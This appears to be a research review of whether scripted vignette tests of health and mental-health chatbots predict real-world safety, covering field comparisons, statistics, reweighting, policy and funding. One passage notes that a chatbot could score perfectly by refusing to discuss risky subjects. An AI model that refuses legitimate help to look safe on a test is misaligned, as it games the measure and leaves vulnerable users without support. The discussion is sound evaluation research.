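| OpenAI's October 2025 update | Hand-picked difficult conversations | Free text | Conversations | None | Model | Compliance with guidelines | Production traffic | Direction of change in all 3 areas |
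| Hard prompts (Williams and colleagues) | Real messages that had caused failures | Free text | 1 new reply | Recorded | Model | Banned content | Later traffic | Direction of 7 in 13 large changes |
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Random real conversations | Free text | 1 new reply | Recorded | Rough copy of the product | 20 behaviours | Later traffic | Direction of 12 in the same 13 changes |
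| SIM-VAIL | Researchers' profiles | Free text | Up to 10 exchanges | Simulated | Models | Risk rating | None | Untested |
| VERA-MH (Bentley and colleagues) | Clinical profiles | Free text | Up to 20 turns | Simulated | Models | Response to suicide risk | None | Untested |
| AMIE (Tu and colleagues) | Scripted cases | Text chat | Many | Actors | Earlier version of the system | Diagnoses, conversation | 98 clinic patients | Good diagnoses, but not the lead over doctors |

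When a prediction about rates or versions proved correct, the researchers had scored the test and the later behaviour by the same standard. The tests of Ash had no such shared standard, so researchers couldn't tell from 20,000 real conversations whether the tests had predicted anything. The researchers in Bihar and Oxford used the same standard for both, but the rates still differed widely.

None of the field comparisons shows whether vignettes can identify the safer of two companies' chatbots. Stamatis and colleagues audited only one product, and OpenAI compared versions of its own.

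### Where the scenarios come from

Williams and colleagues come closest to testing this feature experimentally, because they forecast the same releases using messages chosen in different ways. Randomly chosen recent messages gave better forecasts than hard prompts or older public conversations. The researchers now suspect they should have used only the newest conversations, because even a few months may matter. When Kopka and colleagues replaced standard cases with Reddit posts, the ranking of symptom checkers changed, but the posts also had a different mix of urgency.

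Real conversations also contain situations a researcher would be unlikely to invent. One Ash user explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier was not triggered.

Vignettes can also be based on the accounts of people who have been harmed. In *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025), 283 people with experience of mental health problems described times when a chatbot had affected them badly. From 290 of these accounts, the researchers identified 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour, 21 kinds of psychological impact and 15 kinds of personal context. They then wrote vignettes that follow several paths from a behaviour to its effects, and discussed them in workshops with seven people who had relevant experience.

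These vignettes include what happened to the person afterwards, which most safety tests leave out. In about half of the accounts, the experience had interfered with daily activities. But Chandra and colleagues used the vignettes to develop design advice, not to score chatbots, so the case for their predictive value rests on argument alone. They also recruited only people who had had a bad experience, so the accounts can't show how common such experiences are.

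### Exam questions and real clinical questions

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of clinical AI tools by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They gave five systems 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions with scoring criteria written by doctors. They also used 100 real questions that doctors at the hospital had typed into its GPT-based assistant. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the researchers added the real questions after peer reviewers objected that general models might have trained on the published ones. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

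| System | Exam questions (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The five systems ranked in the same order on the exam questions and the real questions, and only the top two switched places on HealthBench. The exact order means little, since the three general models were within 0.1 points of one another on the real questions, and Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions in 500 on the exam. The gap between general and specialised systems is better supported. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that this gap appeared on most individual questions as well as in the average.

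However, a higher exam score did not mean safer advice. The doctors also rated how safe each answer was and found no significant differences between the systems. Unlike the Oxford trial, where exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, this study had doctors judge finished answers, so no patient had to describe symptoms or decide what to do.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a different set of real questions. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more often than they won, and GPT-5.5 came last at −21.1 points.

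In both studies, the questions had originally been put to the same kind of tool that won. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask different tools different questions. But that can't fully explain the reversal, because OpenEvidence also came first when the same doctors compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. In the NYU study, where AI models judged the HealthBench answers, OpenEvidence came fourth of five.

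Using AI judges doesn't fully explain the reversal either. When Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors, the models also generally ranked OpenEvidence best, though they ranked the other systems differently. The reversal may be partly due to newer model versions or to the switch from scoring answers one at a time to comparing them in pairs.

Commercial interests complicate both studies. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. The company has also accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann says they disclosed all relevant interests. Evidently, a ranking based on one set of real questions won't necessarily hold for another.

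### Answer format and scoring

Experiments show that the answer format and the instructions can change the result. With the same four emergency vignettes, Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured under-triage at 17% with the original prompt and 50% when models answered a patient's message in free text. In a single run, asking GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician raised its accuracy to 90.0%, the highest in the study.

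Making a vignette sound natural can change its medical content. A doctor checked the 60 rewritten messages and found that eight had altered the facts or the urgency. The researchers replaced those eight.

The answer key can be as uncertain as the scoring. In 15 disputed replies, a doctor and at least one LLM judge always agreed on what the chatbot had recommended. But the answer key included the advice the doctor thought was right in only six of them. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the right medical advice rather than how to read the reply.

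Asking a chatbot how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. In the psychiatric triage test, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

None of these experiments had data from real users for comparison, so they can't show which format best predicts real use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest letting the chatbot ask questions and giving it prewritten answers, which would avoid both the forced guess and an unreliable simulated patient. Nobody has yet tested whether that would predict real use better.

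### Turns and pressure from the user

Experiments have also varied the length of conversations and the user's behaviour. Longer histories raised failures to discourage self-harm by 11 percentage points in *DelusionEval*, but SIM-VAIL's results barely changed when conversations that had ended early continued to the full ten exchanges. In *SAFE-Teen*, dependence failures rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined help.

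*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test three health chatbots that people already use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. The simulated users wrote in local languages, misspelled medicine names and revealed their symptoms gradually. The local teams who run the chatbots checked the simulated users against samples of past conversations.

The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but sometimes stopped treating them as urgent when the user downplayed the symptoms without giving new medical information. One chatbot would have passed a test that ended after its first reply, but it later agreed with a user who was 32 weeks pregnant that her baby's reduced movements "can be normal".

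This shows that the failure can occur, but not how often, because the researchers told the simulated users to play down their symptoms. The lead authors also work for the company that makes the simulation tool.

### Bare model or full product

Most of the evidence on this feature, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests of ChatGPT, comes from comparisons that also changed something else. Stamatis and colleagues warn that they compared Ash and other models without the safeguards of the finished products.

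In OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, differences between the simulated system and the live product explained most of the largest errors. Mittal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the live products, with a simulated user messaging each chatbot's WhatsApp number.

### Whether the scorer knows the user

The same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. For example, a 27-year-old runner and a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia might both ask a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less is sensible for the runner but could put the 17-year-old at risk of a relapse.

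*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by putting questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were based on Reddit posts, six on each of eight themes, and left out any details about the person asking.

People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, using factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An LLM judge then scored the same replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for each profile. The table shows the average score across the three chatbots.

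| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9 | 3.0 |

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot up to five facts about the user along with the question. Scores for high-vulnerability users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. The researchers chose some of these facts by asking people what they would probably mention. Real users may reveal less, as participants in the Oxford trial often did in their first messages.

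Because the replies were identical, the drop must come from the information given to the judge. The size of the drop is less certain, because nobody checked the judge against human experts, and the professionals wrote the profiles with the risks of unsafe advice in mind, which made generic advice likely to score badly. Even so, a vignette test without user profiles could make a chatbot look safer than it is for the people most at risk.

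### How much 960 responses are worth

Ramaswamy and colleagues got their 960 responses from 60 vignettes in 16 variants each, so the responses are not independent. Statisticians estimate how many independent responses they are worth with this formula:

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of responses, m is the number of responses per vignette, and ρ is the correlation between results within a vignette. If ρ is 0, every response counts in full. If ρ is 1, only the 60 vignettes count. With an assumed correlation of 0.5:

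960 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 113

The 960 responses would then give about as precise an estimate of the average failure rate as 113 independent ones. The equivalent number may be lower still, because the 60 vignettes are 30 scenarios in two versions each.

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same vignette looks reasonable for the emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 0, 5, 13 and 15 of 16 responses, which gives an estimated correlation of about 0.6, although four vignettes are too few for a precise estimate. Even at 0.5, the 64 emergency responses provide only as much information as about 7.5 independent ones. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the 52% under-triage rate is then 16% to 87%, compared with 39% to 64% if all 64 were independent.

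Adding more variants of each vignette would barely increase the effective sample. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same vignette, four variants of each give an effective sample of 96, and 16 give 113. Raising it above 120 would require new vignettes.

Variants of a vignette are much better for measuring the effect of a single detail. For example, researchers can compare the same vignette with and without a relative's reassuring remark, and the vignette's overall difficulty cancels out.

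The re-tests have the same problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their main statistical tests don't account for several results coming from the same scenario. Some of the differences they found between formats have p-values of about 0.02 and might not remain significant after a suitable correction.

### Reweighting by base rates

Researchers choose the mix of vignettes, but they can correct for it afterwards if they know how common each kind of situation is in real use:

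estimated real rate = sum over situations of (base rate × failure rate in the test)

ChatGPT Health's results show how much the mix of cases can matter. The clear cases in the test were 27% non-urgent, 27% suitable for an appointment within weeks, 33% urgent and 13% emergencies. A hypothetical mix for real use could be 60%, 25%, 13% and 2%, with the failure rate at each level kept as measured.

| Share of all responses | In the test | Reweighted |
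|---|---|---|
| Advice too urgent | 24.8% | 41.9% |
| Advice not urgent enough | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Missed emergencies | 6.9% | 1.0% |

With the new mix, the chatbot would be wrong more often overall, but missed emergencies would make up a far smaller share of all conversations. Reweighting doesn't make the underlying failure rates more precise. If the failure rate in emergencies could be anywhere from 16% to 87%, missed emergencies could make up 0.3% to 1.7% of all conversations.

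To get the base rates, someone has to classify a random sample of real conversations using the same definitions as the test. In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the LLM judge flagged 11 as involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but clinicians found only six. Relying on the judge's flags would have nearly doubled the estimated base rate.

Reweighting also assumes that a chatbot fails as often on the vignettes in each category as it does in real conversations in that category. "Emergency" is probably too broad a category for this assumption to hold. For example, ChatGPT Health often missed the asthma emergency but never the textbook ones. Researchers could use narrower categories, but each failure rate would then be less certain because it would be based on fewer vignettes.

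Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of this guesswork by sampling risky conversations from real traffic more heavily and then correcting for it. If developers drew risky conversations at 50 times the rate of ordinary ones, each risky one would count one-fiftieth as much in the final estimate. The weights would be exact because the developers set the sampling rates, and the sample would contain more of the rare failures.

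Reweighting a test's results cannot give a failure rate for situations the test leaves out. Suppose a test covers 95% of real conversations and the chatbot fails in 1% of those. If nothing is known about the other 5%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. Researchers who give the existing vignettes more weight to make up for the missing situations are only assuming that the two are alike.

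Sampling real conversations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the sample can still miss very rare failures. When a developer adds a new ability to a chatbot, people may also use it in ways that don't appear in any past conversation.

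## How funders and labs should weigh vignette studies

A vignette study can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a particular situation, which is enough for some decisions. Other decisions depend on how often the situation arises or what users do next, and more vignettes can't show either. The table gives the minimum evidence that would reasonably support each decision. No official standard exists, so these thresholds are judgements based on how well earlier tests matched real use.

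| Decision or claim | Are vignettes enough? | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a possible failure | Yes | One unsafe reply to a plausible message |
| Fix a known failure | Yes | The failure recurs in new conversations, and a retest after the fix includes new wordings and harmless messages |
| Block a release | Yes, if the failure is severe and repeatable | It recurs in the full product under several wordings, clinicians agree it could cause death or serious injury, and the current version does better |
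| Claim that an update made a chatbot safer | Only provisionally | Both versions answer the same unpublished cases, and reviewers then score real conversations from before and after the release by the same rules |
| State a failure rate in real use | No | A random sample of real conversations, with enough relevant ones to give a useful margin of error |
| Claim that one product is safer than another | No | Random samples from both products, with the same scoring and similar users, or a trial that assigns people to products at random |
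| Claim that a product is safe overall | No | Audits for each main kind of harm, and follow-up of users and a comparison group |

### Decisions that vignettes can support alone

Investigating a failure takes little time. If a tester finds a chatbot telling a woman with a sore calf to rest at home, the company can start looking for the cause the same day, and a false alarm wastes only a few hours.

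Fixing the failure takes more care because the fix can cause other problems. The easiest way to eliminate unsafe replies is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, which would earn a perfect score on a test that counts only unsafe replies. Morrin points out that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends too early, and that callers to crisis lines often improve while they are still in contact. Labs shouldn't assume that a chatbot's refusal is harmless, though this evidence doesn't prove that it harms anyone. A retest should therefore include messages that deserve an answer, such as a question about how to help a suicidal friend.

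Blocking a release leaves people using the old version, which may be worse, so testers should give both versions the same messages. If both fail equally often, blocking the new one protects nobody, and the company needs to fix the version people already use.

A chatbot can fail repeatedly on the same message without failing every time. If it gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time, 20 attempts have a 36% chance of missing the failure (0.95²⁰), and testers need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating the same vignette adds little to an estimate of a chatbot's average failure rate, but it is the right way to find out how the chatbot handles one dangerous message.

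### The case for cheap scripted tests

Scripted tests can start before a product has any users. Stamatis and colleagues, who argue for auditing real conversations, accept that published test sets are still useful early in development, when there are no real conversations to audit. Outside researchers can also start testing soon after a launch. Ramaswamy and colleagues began their test of ChatGPT Health two days after it launched.

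Outsiders can also run vignette studies without a company's permission. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested nine chatbots through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The audit of Ash, by contrast, depended on the company that makes it.

Scripted tests don't expose anyone to dangerous replies. In November 2025, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. A speaker from MIT said his team uses simulated people to test extreme cases, which avoids using real patients' data (FDA, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, 2025).

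The strongest argument for scripted tests may be that they can cover rare but severe events. OpenAI warns that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Replaying them would have only about a 10% chance of catching it, whereas a scripted test can create the dangerous situation directly.

These tests become less useful over time, however. Stamatis and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 89% on SimpleSafetyTests in earlier research, while the models they tested scored close to 100%. The test can no longer distinguish between the best models, so funders of a new test should also budget for its replacement.

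### Decisions that need field evidence

Comparing two products takes a lot of data. Suppose one fails in 2% of conversations with people at risk and the other in 4%. By the formula used earlier for clinical trials, researchers would need about 1,140 such conversations from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1% of all conversations are with people at risk, they would have to screen about 114,000 conversations per product to find that many.

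A hospital that has to choose a chatbot this month won't have this evidence. It can reasonably use vignettes to rule out a product that repeatedly fails in situations its patients are likely to face. But it shouldn't tell patients that the remaining product is safer in real use.

A claim of overall safety needs even more evidence, because a conversation can harm a user without containing an unsafe reply. Unsafe replies also don't always lead to harm. In one of the three conversations that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures, Ash offered no crisis resources, but the user later reported that the urge to self-harm had gone away. To find out whether a chatbot does more harm than good, researchers would have to follow its users and compare them with similar people who don't use it. No general-purpose chatbot appears to have been studied this way for all the main harms. A company can still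 make a narrower claim, such as how many failures clinicians found in a random sample of a stated number of conversations.

### Five proposals for better evidence

Bean and colleagues want companies to test medical chatbots with human users before release, because neither exam questions nor simulated users reliably predicted how people did in the Oxford trial. Such tests can reveal misunderstandings before anyone gets hurt. But recruiting people takes time, and a company may update its model before the results are in. Reiter's doubts about pretend patients also apply to these tests.

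OpenAI uses deployment simulation to make forecasts, which it checks after release. The company says this requires building infrastructure once, whereas conventional tests take much more manual work. If a company publishes its forecasts in advance, outsiders can also see when it was wrong. But only a company with logs can make such forecasts, and OpenAI scored its own. The accuracy of these forecasts has been mixed so far.

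Stamatis and colleagues have shown how to audit real conversations for suicide and self-injury, and say that other subjects need their own studies. An audit can find problems that nobody thought to script, but only after users have faced them.

Of the five proposals, only Morrin's is designed to track whether people are injured or admitted to hospital. It would link case reports and donated transcripts to health records. Volunteers could also join supervised experiments comparing chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy. However, donors may differ from other users, and the project would also need transcripts from people who came to no harm. Morrin recommends strict privacy protections, including storing names separately and allowing access to the data only within secure research environments.

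Reiter proposes that governments require companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to report them too, perhaps by extending existing product safety schemes. Mandatory reports could reveal new kinds of harm sooner than a planned study. They would miss harm that nobody notices or connects with the chatbot, and researchers couldn't calculate a rate of harm from them unless companies also reported how many people used the product.

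A lab could adopt all five, but it has to decide which to require before a release. Testing with people matters most for a new kind of product, such as a company's first therapy chatbot, because there are no logs from similar users. For a routine update to a popular chatbot, replaying recent conversations is quicker and uses messages from people with real problems.

### Access to logs for outside researchers

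Four of the five proposals would work better if outsiders could see real conversations or usage figures. Reiter complains that companies treat this information as commercially sensitive. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to realistic conversations than outside auditors, and suggests that public collections better than WildChat could narrow the gap.

At the FDA committee's meeting, two speakers from MIT urged the agency to require companies to let independent researchers, clinicians and patients test their models. That access would make scripted tests easier, but it wouldn't show what real users write.

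An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier version of a chatbot bill, SB 1119, that would have let qualified researchers use anonymised, aggregated data from safety audits. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text that the governor signed in September 2026, which contains no such provision. The law does require companies to keep certain conversations for at least three years, for example when they know that a child seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, but it gives researchers no right to see them.

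Companies could let researchers score transcripts on the company's own servers and take away only the counts. The researchers would still need to read a sample themselves, because they would otherwise miss mistakes by an LLM judge.

### What institutions require now

None of the main guidelines, laws or funding programmes for this kind of research appears to require comparing vignette results with real use.

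The CHART Collaborative, a group of clinicians, researchers and journal editors, published the *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) after reviewing 137 studies. Fewer than 40% of them reported key details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. Researchers who follow the guideline's 12 items give the model's version, the prompts, the replies, the standard for a correct answer and the reason for the sample size, and report any potentially harmful replies.

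These details make a study easier to repeat, but the checklist has no item on whether the study's results match real use. The CHART Collaborative stresses that the checklist is not a tool for judging a study's quality, so a study could satisfy every item and still fail to predict harm in real use. The guideline excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time, and refers researchers to other checklists for those. The Collaborative does urge funders to pay for validation studies and for rigorous research in the healthcare setting where people would use the chatbot.

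The FDA's committee came closer to asking for field evidence when it considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. Before approval, its members wanted trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, measures of how well patients function in daily life, and data on how often the device misses safety events. After approval, they wanted companies to watch for changes in performance and give clinicians and patients a way to report harm. They didn't ask anyone to check whether the results before approval predicted those afterwards.

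The committee's advice isn't binding, and the meeting didn't cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, a co-author of the Ash audit, told the committee that low-risk wellness products shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR replied in effect that the distinction between low-risk products and others doesn't work, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

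California has two laws on companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The first, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports may contain nothing else, so they won't show how many users needed a referral or what happened to them. For example, two companies might each report 5,000 referrals when one had 6,000 users at risk and reached most of them, while the other had 50,000 and reached a tenth.

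The second is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. A company that relies only on public tests must explain why it ran no others, but it could avoid having to explain by adding some private vignettes.

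Adam's Law also requires companies to test their safety controls with representative groups of children and parents every two years. These tests check whether people can find and use the controls, but they don't test the chatbot's advice. Independent audits must begin by 2029, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The companies and the state's attorney general must each set up ways to report incidents, which partly meets Reiter's demand.

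Funders mostly leave the choice of evidence to applicants. Wellcome's *Generative AI for anxiety, depression and psychosis* programme, now closed to applications, offered up to £3 million per project. Applicants had to plan how to evaluate their models, but the programme would not fund real-world deployment, even under controlled conditions in a health service. This protects patients from untested systems, but it also prevents researchers from checking during the grant whether their results hold in practice. Researchers could still test a model with volunteers, and the rule doesn't seem to prevent them from analysing conversations with an existing product.

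The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offered grants of up to £200,000 from a total of £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and resilience in society. The institute's larger Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI, awarded £27 million to 60 projects in March 2026 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Neither programme focuses on health chatbots, and neither appears to require researchers to compare their results with real use.

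### One budget, two possible studies

Researchers have described many possible harms but rarely measured how common they are. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles blog, 2026) describes an August 2026 review in which Alexander Diel, John Torous and colleagues listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots and concluded that the rates of problems such as sycophancy remain unclear.

Suppose a funder has £200,000, the most the Challenge Fund offered for one project. Suppose also that nine vignette studies have already found that chatbots miss about 20% of a certain kind of emergency. The funder can pay for a tenth study with new vignettes or pay researchers to pair one of the nine with real conversations. All the figures below are invented.

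For the paired study, the researchers rerun the old vignettes on the current version of one product and draw 30,000 of its recent conversations at random. About 300 of these (1%) involve this kind of emergency. Clinicians then score the replies to the vignettes and to these users by the same rules.

| Missed emergencies in 300 real conversations | Real failure rate (95% confidence interval) | What it would mean |
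|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% (1% to 4%) | The vignettes greatly overstated the rate |
| 60 | 20% (16% to 25%) | The vignettes were about right |
| 120 | 40% (35% to 46%) | The vignettes were too easy |

Any of these results would also help people interpret the other nine studies, at least for similar products and emergencies. A tenth vignette study could make the 20% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds for real users.

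The value of either study depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose the company is considering a safeguard that is worth having only if missed emergencies are common in real use, and there is a 50% chance that they are. Installing it unnecessarily would waste £1 million. Leaving it out when it is needed would cost £2 million, counting the harm to users in money. The expected loss is £500,000 if the company installs it and £1 million if it doesn't, so without more evidence it should install the safeguard.

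Knowing the real rate would remove the expected loss of £500,000. If the researchers have a 60% chance of getting usable logs, and the logs would settle the question, the paired study is worth £300,000:

0.6 × £500,000 = £300,000

Another vignette result near 20% wouldn't change the company's decision, because leaving out the safeguard makes sense only if the chance of needing it falls below one in three. The tenth study could still find an unknown, dangerous failure. If it has a 10% chance of finding one, and fixing that failure would prevent £1 million of harm, the study's expected benefit is £100,000, half its cost.

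The tenth study would be the better choice if its chance of finding such a failure were above 30%, or if the chance of getting the logs were below 20%. A chance above 30% could be realistic for a newly launched product, or for a language or patient group that the first nine studies left out.

The funder can reduce the risk by paying in stages. It could first give the researchers £20,000 to negotiate access to the logs, and release the other £180,000 once the company signs. If the company refuses, the remaining money can still pay for vignettes on an untested subject. The agreement should let the researchers publish whatever they find, because the company might otherwise suppress a result showing that its product misses 40% of emergencies.
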